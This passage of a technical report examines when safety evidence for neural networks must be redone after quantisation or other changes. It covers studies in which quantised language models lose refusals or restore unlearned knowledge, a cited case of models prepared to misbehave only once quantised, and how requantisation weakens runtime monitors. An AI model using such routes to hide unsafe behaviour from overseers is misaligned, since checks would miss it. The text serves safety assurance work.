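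| Cancer imaging system | Faster detection, with sensitivity and specificity above fixed levels | Use on patients outside the intended population |

The ventilator example shows how strict the rule is. The plan covered the change, but the manufacturer altered the method of judging it, so the authorisation no longer applied.

A new platform can clearly fall under a plan that lists it. The 2024 text doesn't mention number formats, so readers must infer how it applies to quantisation. A manufacturer needs a plan only for changes that would otherwise require a new application, broadly those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If conversion to 8 bits could have such an effect, the manufacturer could list it as a planned change with its own limits. Otherwise, the manufacturer would document the conversion in its quality system without a plan. The cancer imaging example is the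 closest comparison because it trades speed against fixed levels of sensitivity and specificity, though it involves retraining rather than rounding.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that authorisation does not automatically extend to changes the plan doesn't specify, so an unlisted conversion isn't covered. This could be a problem for the maker of the skin lesion software. A new phone might meet the camera specification but run the network on an accelerator that quantises some layers at run time. The plan would list the phone but not the new arithmetic. Testing on the phone itself would at least measure the combined effect of both changes.

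Several of the FDA's recommendations answer the usual objections to testing. The agency says manufacturers should keep developers away from the test data and explain how they will prevent developers from learning too much about it through repeated use. Manufacturers should also identify difficult cases and high-risk groups to evaluate. They should compare each new version with the original device as well as the last version, so that small losses permitted at each update can't add up unnoticed.

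If a changed device fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the plan should commit the manufacturer to recording the failure and abandoning the change. FDA allows a retest if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable when a camera was faulty, but a manufacturer that looks for reasons to discount a result only when a build fails gives bad builds extra chances to pass. A bad build with a 5% chance of passing one test by luck has almost a 10% chance of passing at least one of two independent tests.

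The guidance gives no typical values for the limits. Its examples use placeholders such as y% and z%, although FDA wants real plans to include specific criteria whenever possible. FDA also recommends that public summaries of authorised devices outline the planned changes, the test methods and the performance requirements, but leave out trade secrets. Outsiders could then judge whether a manufacturer's limit was demanding, but they might not be able to repeat the test.

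Regulators elsewhere may adopt similar plans. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, the document lists the main elements of a manufacturer's plan and principles for regulators that write their own rules.

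## Whether standard tests show the changes that matter for safety

If a network's ordinary test scores drop whenever its safety gets worse, a new build that keeps those scores needs little further evidence. Otherwise, a pass is weak evidence, and the team has to test each safety claim directly or go back to proofs and bounds. Most of the recent evidence on this question comes from language models, which engineers routinely quantise to 4 bits. Their safety depends on behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime, that benchmarks of knowledge and skill do not measure.

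### Changes that cancel out in an average

Researchers first found hidden damage of this kind in image classifiers. Sara Hooker and colleagues reported in 2020 that compression barely changed overall accuracy but caused a disproportionate number of errors on a small subset of images. Pruning did the most harm to features rare in the training data. In 2022, Qiang Hu and colleagues found that quantised networks disagreed with their originals more often on data that had shifted from the training data, and that the disagreements tended to occur where the top two classes had similar scores. For the braking detector, the rare group might be people in wheelchairs, and the shifted data might be images taken in snow.

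Language models show the same pattern. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared models quantised under six schemes with their 16-bit originals on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only a scheme with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations caused hardly any flips.

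The near balance between corrections and new errors is surprising, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a random change to a wrong answer on a four-option question makes it right only a third of the time. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by margins. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama-2-70B chose its right answers by an average margin of 0.76 and its wrong ones by 0.43, so rounding changed the wrong ones more easily. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. At these rates, a model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right loses 30 right answers and changes 53 wrong ones. If a third of the 53 become right, accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong.

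Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, has the same weakness, because a token that becomes more probable can offset one that becomes less probable. Dutta and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much the two builds differ as well as the ability of each. Flips and the Kullback–Leibler divergence both measure this difference, and they ranked the builds almost identically on MMLU.

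Quantisation can also change a model's social bias without changing its average bias score. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, made five quantised versions of each of ten models and tested them on 13 sets of questions. On some sets, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased with no significant change in the overall bias score. Bias grew by up to 18.6% for some social groups and shrank by up to 14.1% for others. Answers the original model was unsure about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change, and 4-bit versions changed 4 to 6 times as many answers as 8-bit versions did.

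The 21% figure comes from conversations labelled by another model, and such labels can be inconsistent on borderline replies. On two multiple-choice sets, which need no judge, 13 to 14% of answers flipped. Only 11.4% of all comparisons showed a significant change in the overall score after correction for multiple testing, and scores were as likely to improve as to worsen. In this study, a claim about a model's average bias would usually have remained true after quantisation, but a claim about its treatment of one group might not have.

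### Refusals lost while quality scores held

A loss of refusals is more worrying than a flip, because it goes in one direction. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and number format for the quality of their text and for how often they refused harmful requests. In nine of them, quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used GPTQ or AWQ, a method that protects the weights that matter most to a layer's output. These are five of the nine:

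| Model and format | Change in quality score, points | Change in refusals, points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The quality score in the table is BERTScore, which measures how closely a reply resembles a reference text. Rounding a model's weights is unlikely to make it 8 points better, so the gain for Llama 3.2 1B suggests that the score reflects something other than quality, such as a change of style. The results are strong evidence against approving a build on text similarity, but weaker evidence against relying on a demanding test of ability. They also depend on how refusals are counted. One 3-bit build is on the list with a loss of 13.6 points, but by the judge model's labels, no 3-bit build's refusal rate changed by more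 than 8.2 points.

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported some of the most alarming figures. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3% of a set of harmful requests and scored 6.65 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The next table shows results for the same model after quantisation by three methods that also train it, in this case on ten harmless examples.

| Method | Harmful requests fulfilled, 8-bit | Harmful requests fulfilled, 4-bit | MT-Bench, 4-bit |
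|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 6.40 |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 6.71 |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 6.40 |

With LLM-QAT, the conversation score rose slightly while harmful compliance rose from 0.3% to 16.9%, so a team that checked only the conversation score would have preferred the new build.

Rounding is probably not the main cause, because the 8-bit builds lost almost as much safety as the 4-bit ones, even though an 8-bit grid over the same range is 17 times as fine. The training is a more likely cause, since Fraser and colleagues found that new fine-tuning content lowers safety by itself. Training a full-precision copy on the same ten examples would show how much of the loss comes from training alone. When the ten examples were themselves harmful, compliance reached 85.3%, so a safety argument for a build made this way has to cover the data used in quantisation.

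Chen and colleagues also tested AWQ, which involves no fine-tuning. With more random sampling of the replies, the original model complied with 29.8% of requests and the 4-bit build with 42.4%, a rise of 12.6 percentage points. The original's 0.3% was measured with less random sampling, so it is not a fair baseline for the 4-bit build's 42.4%.

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), Kharinaev and colleagues tested 66 quantised variants of four models on four safety benchmarks. They made the variants with four post-training methods and two that train the model. Both kinds of method could reduce safety, and the training-based ones tended to be less safe. No method was best on every benchmark, model and bit width, so a team can't adopt one method for its good safety record and rely on it in every case.

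Whether ordinary tests raise the alarm can depend on which ones the team runs. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, gave 300 prompts per test to four builds of Qwen3-4B:

| Test | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit AWQ | Other 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows explicit instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Succeeds on ordinary user requests | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |
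| Complies with deceptive requests | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Fulfils unsafe requests | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |

The build in the last column would have passed the instruction test, where it lost only one point, although its measured willingness to deceive rose by 11 points. Its 8.3-point loss on the test of ordinary user requests would have given a warning. The AWQ build was the worst at following instructions and the best at refusing unsafe requests.

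With 300 prompts, some of these differences could be due to chance. If the builds' results were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in deception less than 1% of the time, but it would produce a gap as large as the rise in unsafe requests from 14.7% to 19.0% about 15% of the time. Comparing the builds prompt by prompt would give a more precise answer.

In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the same kind of 4-bit quantisation raised the share of unsafe requests fulfilled from 56.7% to 77.6%. The failure would have been obvious, because the model's score on programming tasks fell from 41.5% to 9.2% and 42% of its replies to the unsafe requests were repetitive nonsense. A loss of safety is harder to notice, and so more dangerous, in a build that still works well.

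### Short tests and open-ended answers

In all the studies so far, a refusal test or a bias score would reveal a harmful change. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a behaviour that neither detects. Ferrara compressed Qwen3.6-27B in steps down to about one bit per weight. At every step, the model refused about 98% of directly harmful requests and scored about 97% on multiple-choice questions that invite a stereotyped guess. Ferrara then asked it open-ended questions in eight languages that left room to volunteer a stereotype. According to a judge from an unrelated model family, it volunteered one in 24% to 27% of answers.

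Whether compression appeared to increase stereotyping depended on the judge. The independent judge found stereotypes in roughly the same share of answers from the 4-bit build (23.8%) and the 1-bit build (26.6%). A smaller judge from the same family as the tested model found them in far fewer answers, but the share rose from 4.2% to 7.8%. In a wider screen of five model families, the changes between 8 and 2 bits were within the margin of error under both judges. Ferrara therefore treats the rise with compression as provisional and the gap between short tests and open-ended answers as established.

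The gap matters for any safety argument that relies on refusal and multiple-choice tests, but quantisation isn't necessarily the cause. If the unquantised model volunteers stereotypes just as often, the original argument was already wrong, and repeating its tests on every new build would miss the problem again. Reasoning before answering roughly halved the rate of volunteered stereotypes for Qwen but made no difference for Gemma, so switching reasoning off to save time could also change a build's safety.

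Compression does sometimes change multiple-choice scores. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), three models chose stereotyped answers more often with each reduction in bits, and answered "unknown" less often. At 3 bits, Mistral-7B picked the stereotype more often than random guessing would. The scores of Ferrara's model, however, stayed steady even near one bit. Ferrara suggests this may be because the model's training data contained similar questions, so it had learned the format.

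Safety scores can also fall together with ordinary ones. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* that perplexity is a misleading guide to safety after quantisation. They quantised the weights and activations of Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits and measured its score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safe behaviour. The last row is their own method, CAQ.

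| Build | Perplexity (lower is better) | Average accuracy, 11 tasks | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.23 | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| DuQuant | 9.22 | 62.3% | 51.6% |
| QuaRot | 8.81 | 63.0% | 54.8% |
| SpinQuant | 8.57 | 64.6% | 54.9% |
| OSTQuant | 8.29 | 65.3% | 57.5% |
| CAQ | 8.41 | 65.5% | 60.1% |

The four older methods rank in the same order on perplexity, accuracy and safety, from DuQuant (worst) to OSTQuant (best), so a team choosing among them by perplexity alone would have picked the safest. The order holds only roughly for Llama-2-7B. CAQ is better evidence for the paper's argument, because its perplexity is slightly worse than OSTQuant's but its safety score is 2.6 points higher.

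CAQ keeps the quantised model's predictions close to those of the safety-trained model. It also pushes them away from those of the model before safety training, but only on the tokens where those two models differ most. Methods that minimise the overall error give these tokens no extra weight, so they can lose safety training without a large rise in the error.

### Forgotten knowledge that rounding restores

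Developers sometimes use unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular material such as private data or copyrighted text, and then test whether the model can still reproduce it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that 8-bit versions of such models behaved much like the full-precision ones, but 4-bit versions tended to recover the forgotten knowledge. Wee and colleagues put the recovery at up to 83%.

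For example, suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.30 to 0.31. If the 4-bit step is 0.1, both values round to 0.3, and quantisation erases the change. An 8-bit grid over the same range has a step of about 0.006, which keeps the two values distinct. Developers want to preserve the model's other abilities, so unlearning methods tend to change the weights very little, and small changes are the most likely to be lost in rounding.

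A good general score is not evidence against this failure, since a model that remembers more may well score higher. The test of forgetting would catch the failure, but only if the team repeats it on the 4-bit build. The bounded-difference view also works poorly in this case, because the 4-bit build may be close to the unlearned model on average and still differ from it on what the claim is about.

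If safety training also changes the weights only slightly, rounding could undo it in the same way. Quantised models would then generally refuse less, but the evidence does not consistently show this. Agnihotri and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that someone can also deliberately prepare a model to behave well in full precision and misbehave only once quantised.

### Evidence that mild quantisation changes little

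Particular quantisation methods caused the largest drops in refusals, and milder formats often did no measurable harm. Kadadekar also tested the formats of llama.cpp, which store some layers more precisely than others. At the common 4-bit setting, Q4_K_M, and at every setting with more bits, no model's refusal rate, as labelled by the judge, changed by more than 2.8 points. Kadadekar's protocol still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after its direct safety tests, so even this setting isn't safe for every model.

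*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) concludes that quantisation consistently reduces fairness and safety, but its fairness results are mixed, and some scores improve. On StereoSet, whose score combines language ability with freedom from stereotypes, Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 64.2 in full precision to between 64.9 and 66.1 under five quantisation methods. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell under four of the five methods and rose under GPTQ, but never by more than 0.5 points. Gemma-7B's score on a test of toxicity judgements fell from 0.487 to 0.412 under AWQ and rose to 0.551 under another method.

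Al Hakim and colleagues also summarise earlier studies that disagree. In one, moderate quantisation sometimes made models harder to attack, while stronger quantisation made them easier to attack. In another, quantised models were better at resisting attacks developed on other models but worse at resisting direct attacks. A third found that Llama 2 models at 4 bits or more kept or improved their fairness. If quantisation sometimes improves safety, its average effect over many models may be near zero, so a team can't rely on that average to show that its own model hasn't become less safe.

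Larger models may be more stable. Dutta and colleagues found that one 4-bit scheme changed 12.8% of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's right answers on MMLU, compared with 8.7% at 13 billion parameters and 5.0% at 70 billion. Al Hakim and colleagues report that Kharinaev and colleagues also found larger models more consistent across methods. But Hua and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models in the range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The advantage may appear only over a wider range of sizes, or may apply to knowledge and not to bias. Most of the refusal results come from small models (at most 7 billion parameters in Kadadekar's study), so they may overstate the danger for much larger ones.

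### What a "4-bit" label leaves out

Some of the disagreement between studies may come from comparing builds that share a label and little else. Ferrara divided each file's total weight storage by its number of parameters. A "4-bit" build of Qwen3.6-27B used 5.2 bits per weight and a "2-bit" build used 2.8. The conventional low-bit builds used 11% to 40% more bits per weight than their labels stated, so the labels made the compression sound stronger than it was. (The paper's wording is inconsistent on this point, but its measurements are clear.)

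The quantiser gives the extra bits to parts of the network it treats as sensitive. In the "2-bit" build, most layers used about 2.1 bits, but the attention layers used 3.6 and the output layer 4.5. Ferrara points out that quantisers choose these parts by how much they affect the model's ability, so the weights behind unbiased answers may not be among them. The file also doesn't determine whether the runtime multiplies in 16-bit or 4-bit arithmetic.

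The measured number of bits per weight describes a build better than its label does, but it does not predict safety either. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared two builds of Qwen2.5-3B that both used 5.0 bits per weight. In a test that began the model's reply with compliant text, the build from Apple's MLX software produced harmful content 4.1 points more often than the original model. The other build, in llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format, showed no shift.

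### Separating an effect of quantisation from noise

Refusals change for many reasons unrelated to quantisation. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated 876 harmful prompts with different random seeds and levels of sampling randomness. Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision on whether to refuse for 5.1% of prompts at the least random setting and 23.6% at the most random. Researchers who ran each build once with random sampling could mistake that variation for damage from quantisation.

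Kaya removed the randomness, so running the same 16-bit weights again gave exactly the same text. An 8-bit build that predicted reference text as well as the original still changed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, depending on the model. The share of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points, which chance could explain. Flips in individual verdicts, including many that other studies report, are therefore poor evidence of damage unless they outnumber those that a harmless change produces. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a similar rule in work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who count only the flips beyond those caused by a different engine, a restart or a different batch.

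By that standard, Kaya found two real shifts at 4 bits in three small models, in opposite directions. When a reply had already begun to comply, Qwen2.5-3B continued into content the judge rated harmful 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. When Llama-3.2-3B started its own replies to adversarial prompts, it complied with 34.8% of them, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the drop was not purely a gain in safety. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test.

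The direction of the shift came from the particular pattern of rounding errors, rather than from a general difference in how the two models react to disturbed weights. Kaya tested this by shuffling the rounding errors of all the weights, which kept their sizes but destroyed their pattern, and adding them to the original model. Single shuffles moved the results by several points either way, but the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the shift, and scaling them changed the shift almost in proportion. The pattern changes whenever an engineer alters the group size, the scale rule or the method.

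This counts against using any single ordinary score as a screen. At half the real error, Llama-3.2-3B predicted text almost as well as before, but its compliance with adversarial prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points. The MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B lost more predictive ability than builds in the other formats compared, but showed no shift towards harmful replies. Internal measurements did not help much either. Kaya measured how far each build moved the model's internal values along a direction linked to refusal, and found that the values also moved in builds whose behaviour had not changed. Kadadekar found that such measurements barely distinguished dangerous builds from harmless ones. A check on how the openings of refusals had changed did better and needed little computation. It flagged all ten dangerous or nearly dangerous builds and cleared 23 of 45, but Kadadekar had tuned it on those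 same builds.

Having people label the replies would also remove doubt about the judge's scores. Qwen2.5-3B's shift was 6.2 points by Kaya's judge but 19.4 by human labels, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Much of the difference came from replies cut off at 128 tokens, which the human labels counted as harmful once they had clearly begun to comply. The author alone labelled the replies, without knowing which build had written them. A second person might have labelled some differently, so the direction of the shift is better established than its size.

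To test the three views directly, researchers could first set acceptance limits on the ordinary scores for ability and for distance from the original model. They would apply these limits to a few hundred builds of models of many sizes, then measure refusals, bias and open-ended answers in every build that passed. They would also run the full-precision model and an 8-bit build on the same prompts for comparison, and have people check the automated judge. Ordinary tests would be a reasonable screen if only one or two of 200 accepted builds had become less safe by more than the 8-bit build's variation, but not if 40 had. Kadadekar's study comes close to this design, but it scored quality largely by similarity to reference texts and took all its safety labels from models.

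## Deciding which changes need re-verification

A team can choose among the three views separately for each piece of evidence, because each piece depends on particular parts of the build. After a single change, the team may be able to keep one result and carry another over with a bound, but have to redo a third.

### The procedure

1. Identify the old and new builds exactly.
2. List every difference between them.
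3. For each piece of evidence, find which of the changed properties it relied on.
4. Choose the lightest response that still supports the claim.
5. Record the reason.

A build record needs the weights of the reference model, the exported graph, the quantisation scheme, the calibration images, the resulting scales and zero points, the compiler and library versions with their flags, and the target processor with its driver and number of cores. If the team trained the network itself, the record should also cover the training run. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) lists training data and configuration among the things developers should document fully.

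A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, shows whether the file has changed. A hash of the finished program is not enough by itself to decide whether re-verification is needed, because some compilers embed the date in the program, which changes the hash without changing the arithmetic. The hash also doesn't detect a change of processor, and Schlögl and colleagues found that the same software can give different outputs on a processor with more cores.

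The team should compare the two records to find the differences, because a change request's title may omit most of them. For example, a change titled "runtime upgrade" may also bring new calibration tables.

Tracing is easiest if engineers record what each result depends on when they produce it. A proof report should give the arithmetic and rounding rule that the verifier modelled, and a monitor report should name the layer the monitor reads and the build it was tuned on. If a result has no such record, it is safest to assume it depended on everything.

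| Response | When it is enough |
|---|---|
| None | No changed property can affect the result |
| Bit-exact comparison | The arithmetic should be identical, and the team can explain why |
| Bounded-difference check | The claim has slack, and the bound covers the same inputs as the claim |
| Regression test on the target | The evidence was a test, and the team sets the limits before it sees the new results |
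| Full re-verification | Nothing lighter works |

A bit-exact comparison on archived frames can miss a difference that appears only at extreme values, so the team should add artificial inputs that push the sums towards overflow. The team should also compare every layer's output, because a later clamp can remove a difference before it reaches the final scores, but a monitor that reads an earlier layer would still receive the changed value.

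If a build fails a bit-exact comparison or a bounded-difference check, the team can move on to the next response, because a build may differ from the old one and still be safe. Failing a regression test is more serious because the new build has not met the limit for the claim itself.

The record of each decision can be short. An entry might read, "The miss rate depends on the network's outputs, and the weight scales changed. We retested on the car's processor and found 48 misses in 5,000 obstacles, against a limit of 83." A decision not to retest also needs an entry, so that a later reviewer can check the reason.

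### Six changes and five pieces of evidence

The next table applies the procedure to the braking detector, assuming static quantisation. "Compare" means a bit-exact comparison, "bound" a bounded-difference check, "test" a regression test on the target, and "redo" full re-verification.

| Change | Miss rate | Robustness proof | Monitor threshold | Fault injection | Execution time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
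| Same arithmetic, recompiled | Compare | Compare | Compare internal values | Stands if memory layout and error protection are unchanged | Redo |
| New runtime | Test | Bound, otherwise redo | Test, retune if needed | Redo | Redo |
| New scale granularity or zero point | Test | Bound, otherwise redo | Retune | Redo | Redo |
| Lower bit width | Test | Usually redo | Retune | Redo | Redo |
| New calibration images | Test | Bound, otherwise redo | Retune | Redo for activations, spot-check for weights | Stands if the code does the same work |
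| Retraining | Test, including each rare hazard | Redo | Rebuild | Redo | Stands if the code does the same work |

Of these changes, recompiling affects execution time the most and retraining the least, although retraining is otherwise the largest change and recompiling the smallest. A recompiled program may run different instructions, whereas a retrained network of the same shape can run the same instructions with new weights.

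If one release contains several changes, the team should take the strictest entry in each column. Even that may be too lenient when changes interact, for example when the team retrains the network but reuses the old activation ranges.

The robustness column also depends on what the verifier modelled. If the proof was for the reference model in exact arithmetic, comparing the old and new builds can extend the proof to the new build only if an existing argument already links it to the old one.

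### Monitors tuned on old activations

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2020) proposed a monitor that records the range of values each watched neuron takes on known inputs and raises an alarm when a new input produces values outside those ranges. Requantisation can shift these values slightly, so an ordinary frame near the edge of a range may trigger the alarm.

A small shift in a monitor's scores can greatly change its alarm rate. Suppose the braking monitor's score for ordinary frames follows a normal distribution, and the team set the threshold four standard deviations above the average. About 3 frames in 100,000 then cause a false alarm, or roughly one an hour at 10 frames per second. If a new build raises every score by half a standard deviation, the rate rises to about eight an hour.

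A downward shift in scores is harder to notice and more dangerous. Suppose frames from a dirty lens score, on average, 4.5 standard deviations above ordinary frames, with the same spread. The old build flags 69% of them. If all scores fall by half a standard deviation, the monitor flags only 50%, and the only visible sign is that drivers get fewer false alarms.

The team can reset the false-alarm rate with unlabelled recordings of ordinary driving. To check that the monitor still catches dirty lenses, the team also needs recordings made through dirty lenses. Retuning on ordinary frames alone would restore the rate of one hand-over an hour even if the new build had made unusual frames look ordinary.

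Some monitors have no threshold to rescale. The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2019) stores which neurons are on or off for known inputs and compares each new pattern with the stored ones. With a quantisation step of 0.024, an activation of 0.01 rounds to zero, which turns the neuron off. Collecting the patterns again on the new build fixes this. A monitor that reads the camera frame directly avoids the problem, unless the team quantises the monitor too.

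### Fault injection under a new number format

Li, Hari and colleagues injected faults into simulated neural network accelerators and found that resilience depended on the data type, the values, the type of layer and how often the hardware reused a value (*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, 2017). Changing the number format alters the data type and the values, and often the amount of reuse.

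The percentage of harmless bit flips, the usual summary of a fault-injection test, can become misleading when the bit width is lowered. In a signed symmetric scheme, flipping a weight's top bit changes the weight by about the largest value the scheme can represent, whether it uses 8 bits or 4. Going from 8 to 4 bits therefore halves the number of bits that radiation or a failing memory cell could flip, but leaves the number of dangerous bits the same. The share of flips that do serious damage roughly doubles, so the old percentage of harmless flips no longer applies. The number of serious flips per hour stays about the same, so a safety claim about failures per hour might still hold.

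Per-channel scales add places where faults can occur. Suppose a layer has 36,864 one-byte weights and 64 output channels, and the runtime stores each scale as a 32-bit floating-point number. Scales make up about 0.01% of the stored bits if the whole layer shares one, and about 0.7% if each channel has its own. A flip in the top exponent bit of one of these per-channel scales would ruin the whole channel. The old test injected faults into a build with a single scale, so it provides little evidence about this kind of failure.

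A network's accuracy under random faults is also a poor guide to its accuracy under deliberate ones. In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan searched for the most damaging bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18. Flipping 13 of its 93 million bits reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while flipping 100 random bits reduced it by less than one percentage point. The most damaging bits depend on the exact weights and scales, so a team that protects only those bits has to repeat the search whenever the weights or scales change.

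### Execution time

*The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* (Wilhelm et al., 2008) describes two main ways to estimate a program's longest running time. Static analysis derives an upper bound from the program and a model of the processor. Measurement records how long the program takes on chosen inputs and can miss the slowest case. Both start from the compiled program, so a change to that program requires a new estimate.

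A faster routine may not lower the bound on execution time. Wilhelm and colleagues describe timing anomalies, in which a step that finishes sooner, such as a memory read served from the cache, makes the whole program slower. Using fewer bits can also slow inference. A processor without 4-bit arithmetic has to unpack each weight before using it, and an accelerator that does not support per-channel scales may pass the layer to a slower processor.

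Retraining and recalibration leave the execution time unchanged only if the code does the same work for all values. Some runtimes skip multiplications by zero. If 60% of the activations were zero in the old network and 40% are in the new one, the processor has to do 50% more multiplications. This would invalidate a maximum execution time measured on the old network, but not a static bound that assumed no zeros.

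### From asymmetric per-tensor to symmetric per-channel

Suppose the braking team wants to replace asymmetric per-tensor weights with symmetric per-channel ones to recover some accuracy. The build records show these differences:

| Property | Old build | New build |
|---|---|---|
| Reference weights | Version 12 | Version 12 |
| Stored weights | 8-bit, asymmetric, per-tensor | 8-bit, symmetric, per-channel |
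| Activation scheme | 8-bit, asymmetric, per-tensor | The same |
| Calibration images | Set C | Set C |
| Activation scales | As recorded | Slightly different in most layers |
| Convolution routines | Per-tensor version | Per-channel version |
| Processor | Arm, four cores | The same |

The change request mentioned only the stored weights, but the activation scales also changed because the team's conversion tool measures activation ranges after rounding the weights. Measuring the ranges on the floating-point network would have left the scales unchanged. The saturation fault that ONNX Runtime documents for some x86 chips does not apply because the network runs on an Arm processor.

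The team first tries to carry over the miss rate. The old build missed 60 of 5,000 obstacles, and the 2% claim is supported only up to 83 misses, so the new build can miss at most 23 more. On the test images, the scores of the two builds differ by up to 0.09, so any image with an old margin below 0.18 could flip. Of the obstacles that the old build detected, 140 have margins below 0.18, so the new build could miss up to 200. This bound is above 83, so it can't support the claim.

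The regression test decides the question. The new build misses 12 obstacles that the old one detected and detects 24 that the old one missed, leaving 48 misses in total. The team examines the 12 new misses and checks false alarms and each rare hazard against separate limits. Trying to establish a bound saved no work, because measuring the 0.09 had already required running all the images and labels were available.

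For the robustness proof, the bound is more useful. The verifier had proved for 200 sample frames that "obstacle" wins in the reference model by at least 0.10 under every permitted disturbance. An analysis of the new build shows that its scores stay within 0.045 of the reference model's around 170 of those frames. Twice 0.045 is 0.09, so these proofs carry over. The team tries to verify the other 30 frames directly on the new build and succeeds with 22. The claim then covers 192 frames. (These figures suppose a small network. If the detector were too large for the tools, the team would have to withdraw the claim about the new build.)

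The monitor, the fault injection and the execution time all need new results, for the reasons already given. The team must redo:

- the tests for missed obstacles and false alarms, on the car's processor
- the bound on the difference for 170 frames, and the proofs for the other 30
- the monitor's threshold, and its test on unusual frames
- the fault injection, now including the per-channel scales
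- the worst-case execution time.

The following stand:

- the hazard analysis and the 2% limit
- the test images and their labels
- the choice of calibration images
- the training records, and test results that describe the reference model
- the reference model's proofs for 170 frames
- the evidence about the camera and the brakes.

Most of the work that remains valid after a change, such as labelling images and analysing hazards, took people a long time. Computers do most of the work the team repeats, so it is easier to justify rerunning a test when the team is unsure whether the change affects its result.

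### How the severity of harm changes the answer

ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how hard the harm would be to avoid. The highest ratings on all three give the strictest level, ASIL D. Lowering any one of them by a step gives ASIL C.

The same detector can therefore need different treatment in different vehicles. If it misses a pedestrian in an ordinary car, an attentive driver can often brake. In a driverless shuttle nobody can, so the hazard moves up a level although the network is identical. One reasonable scale would be:

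| Use of the detector | Recompiled with the same arithmetic | Changed to per-channel scales |
|---|---|---|
| Parking chime | Compare a few hundred archived frames | Regression test on existing images |
| Braking, with an attentive driver | Compare every layer on all archived frames | The full list of repeated work above |
| Driverless shuttle | Also inspect the compiled code for changes in rounding or order | Also use fresh images and an independent reviewer |

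Cheap checks are worth making almost everywhere. If a bit-exact comparison costs €200 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing a serious fault, it pays for itself when the fault would do more than €200,000 of harm, as a serious crash easily would. Severity matters more in deciding whether to do expensive work, such as renewing thousands of proofs or collecting new examples of a rare hazard.

The severity of a failure also affects how sure the team must be that a piece of evidence doesn't depend on what changed. For a parking chime, an engineer's judgement that new calibration images do not affect the timing may be enough. For the shuttle, someone should confirm that the compiled code is the same.

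### Change management in automotive standards

The change management clause in Part 8 of ISO 26262 sets out much the same procedure. Someone submits a change request that identifies the configuration it applies to, engineers analyse the effect on safety and on existing work products, and authorised people decide on the request and record the decision. The standard was written for conventional software, where reviewers can usually see which functions an edit touches, but changing the quantisation scale in one layer of a neural network can affect every output.

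In ISO 26262, "calibration data" means parameter values that engineers apply after the software build, such as an engine's idle speed. Calibration images for a neural network are not calibration data in this sense, but the activation scales computed from them could be if the team loads the scales separately. A review that covers only source code could then miss a change to the scales.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates its main requirements and applies them to a traffic-sign detector. Developers must identify the differences between the development environment and the environment in which the system will run, evaluate how these could affect the safety requirements, and take measures if necessary. Every test of an AI component needs pass and fail criteria.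 ISO 26262 still covers random hardware faults, so the fault-injection results fall under a different standard from the miss rate.

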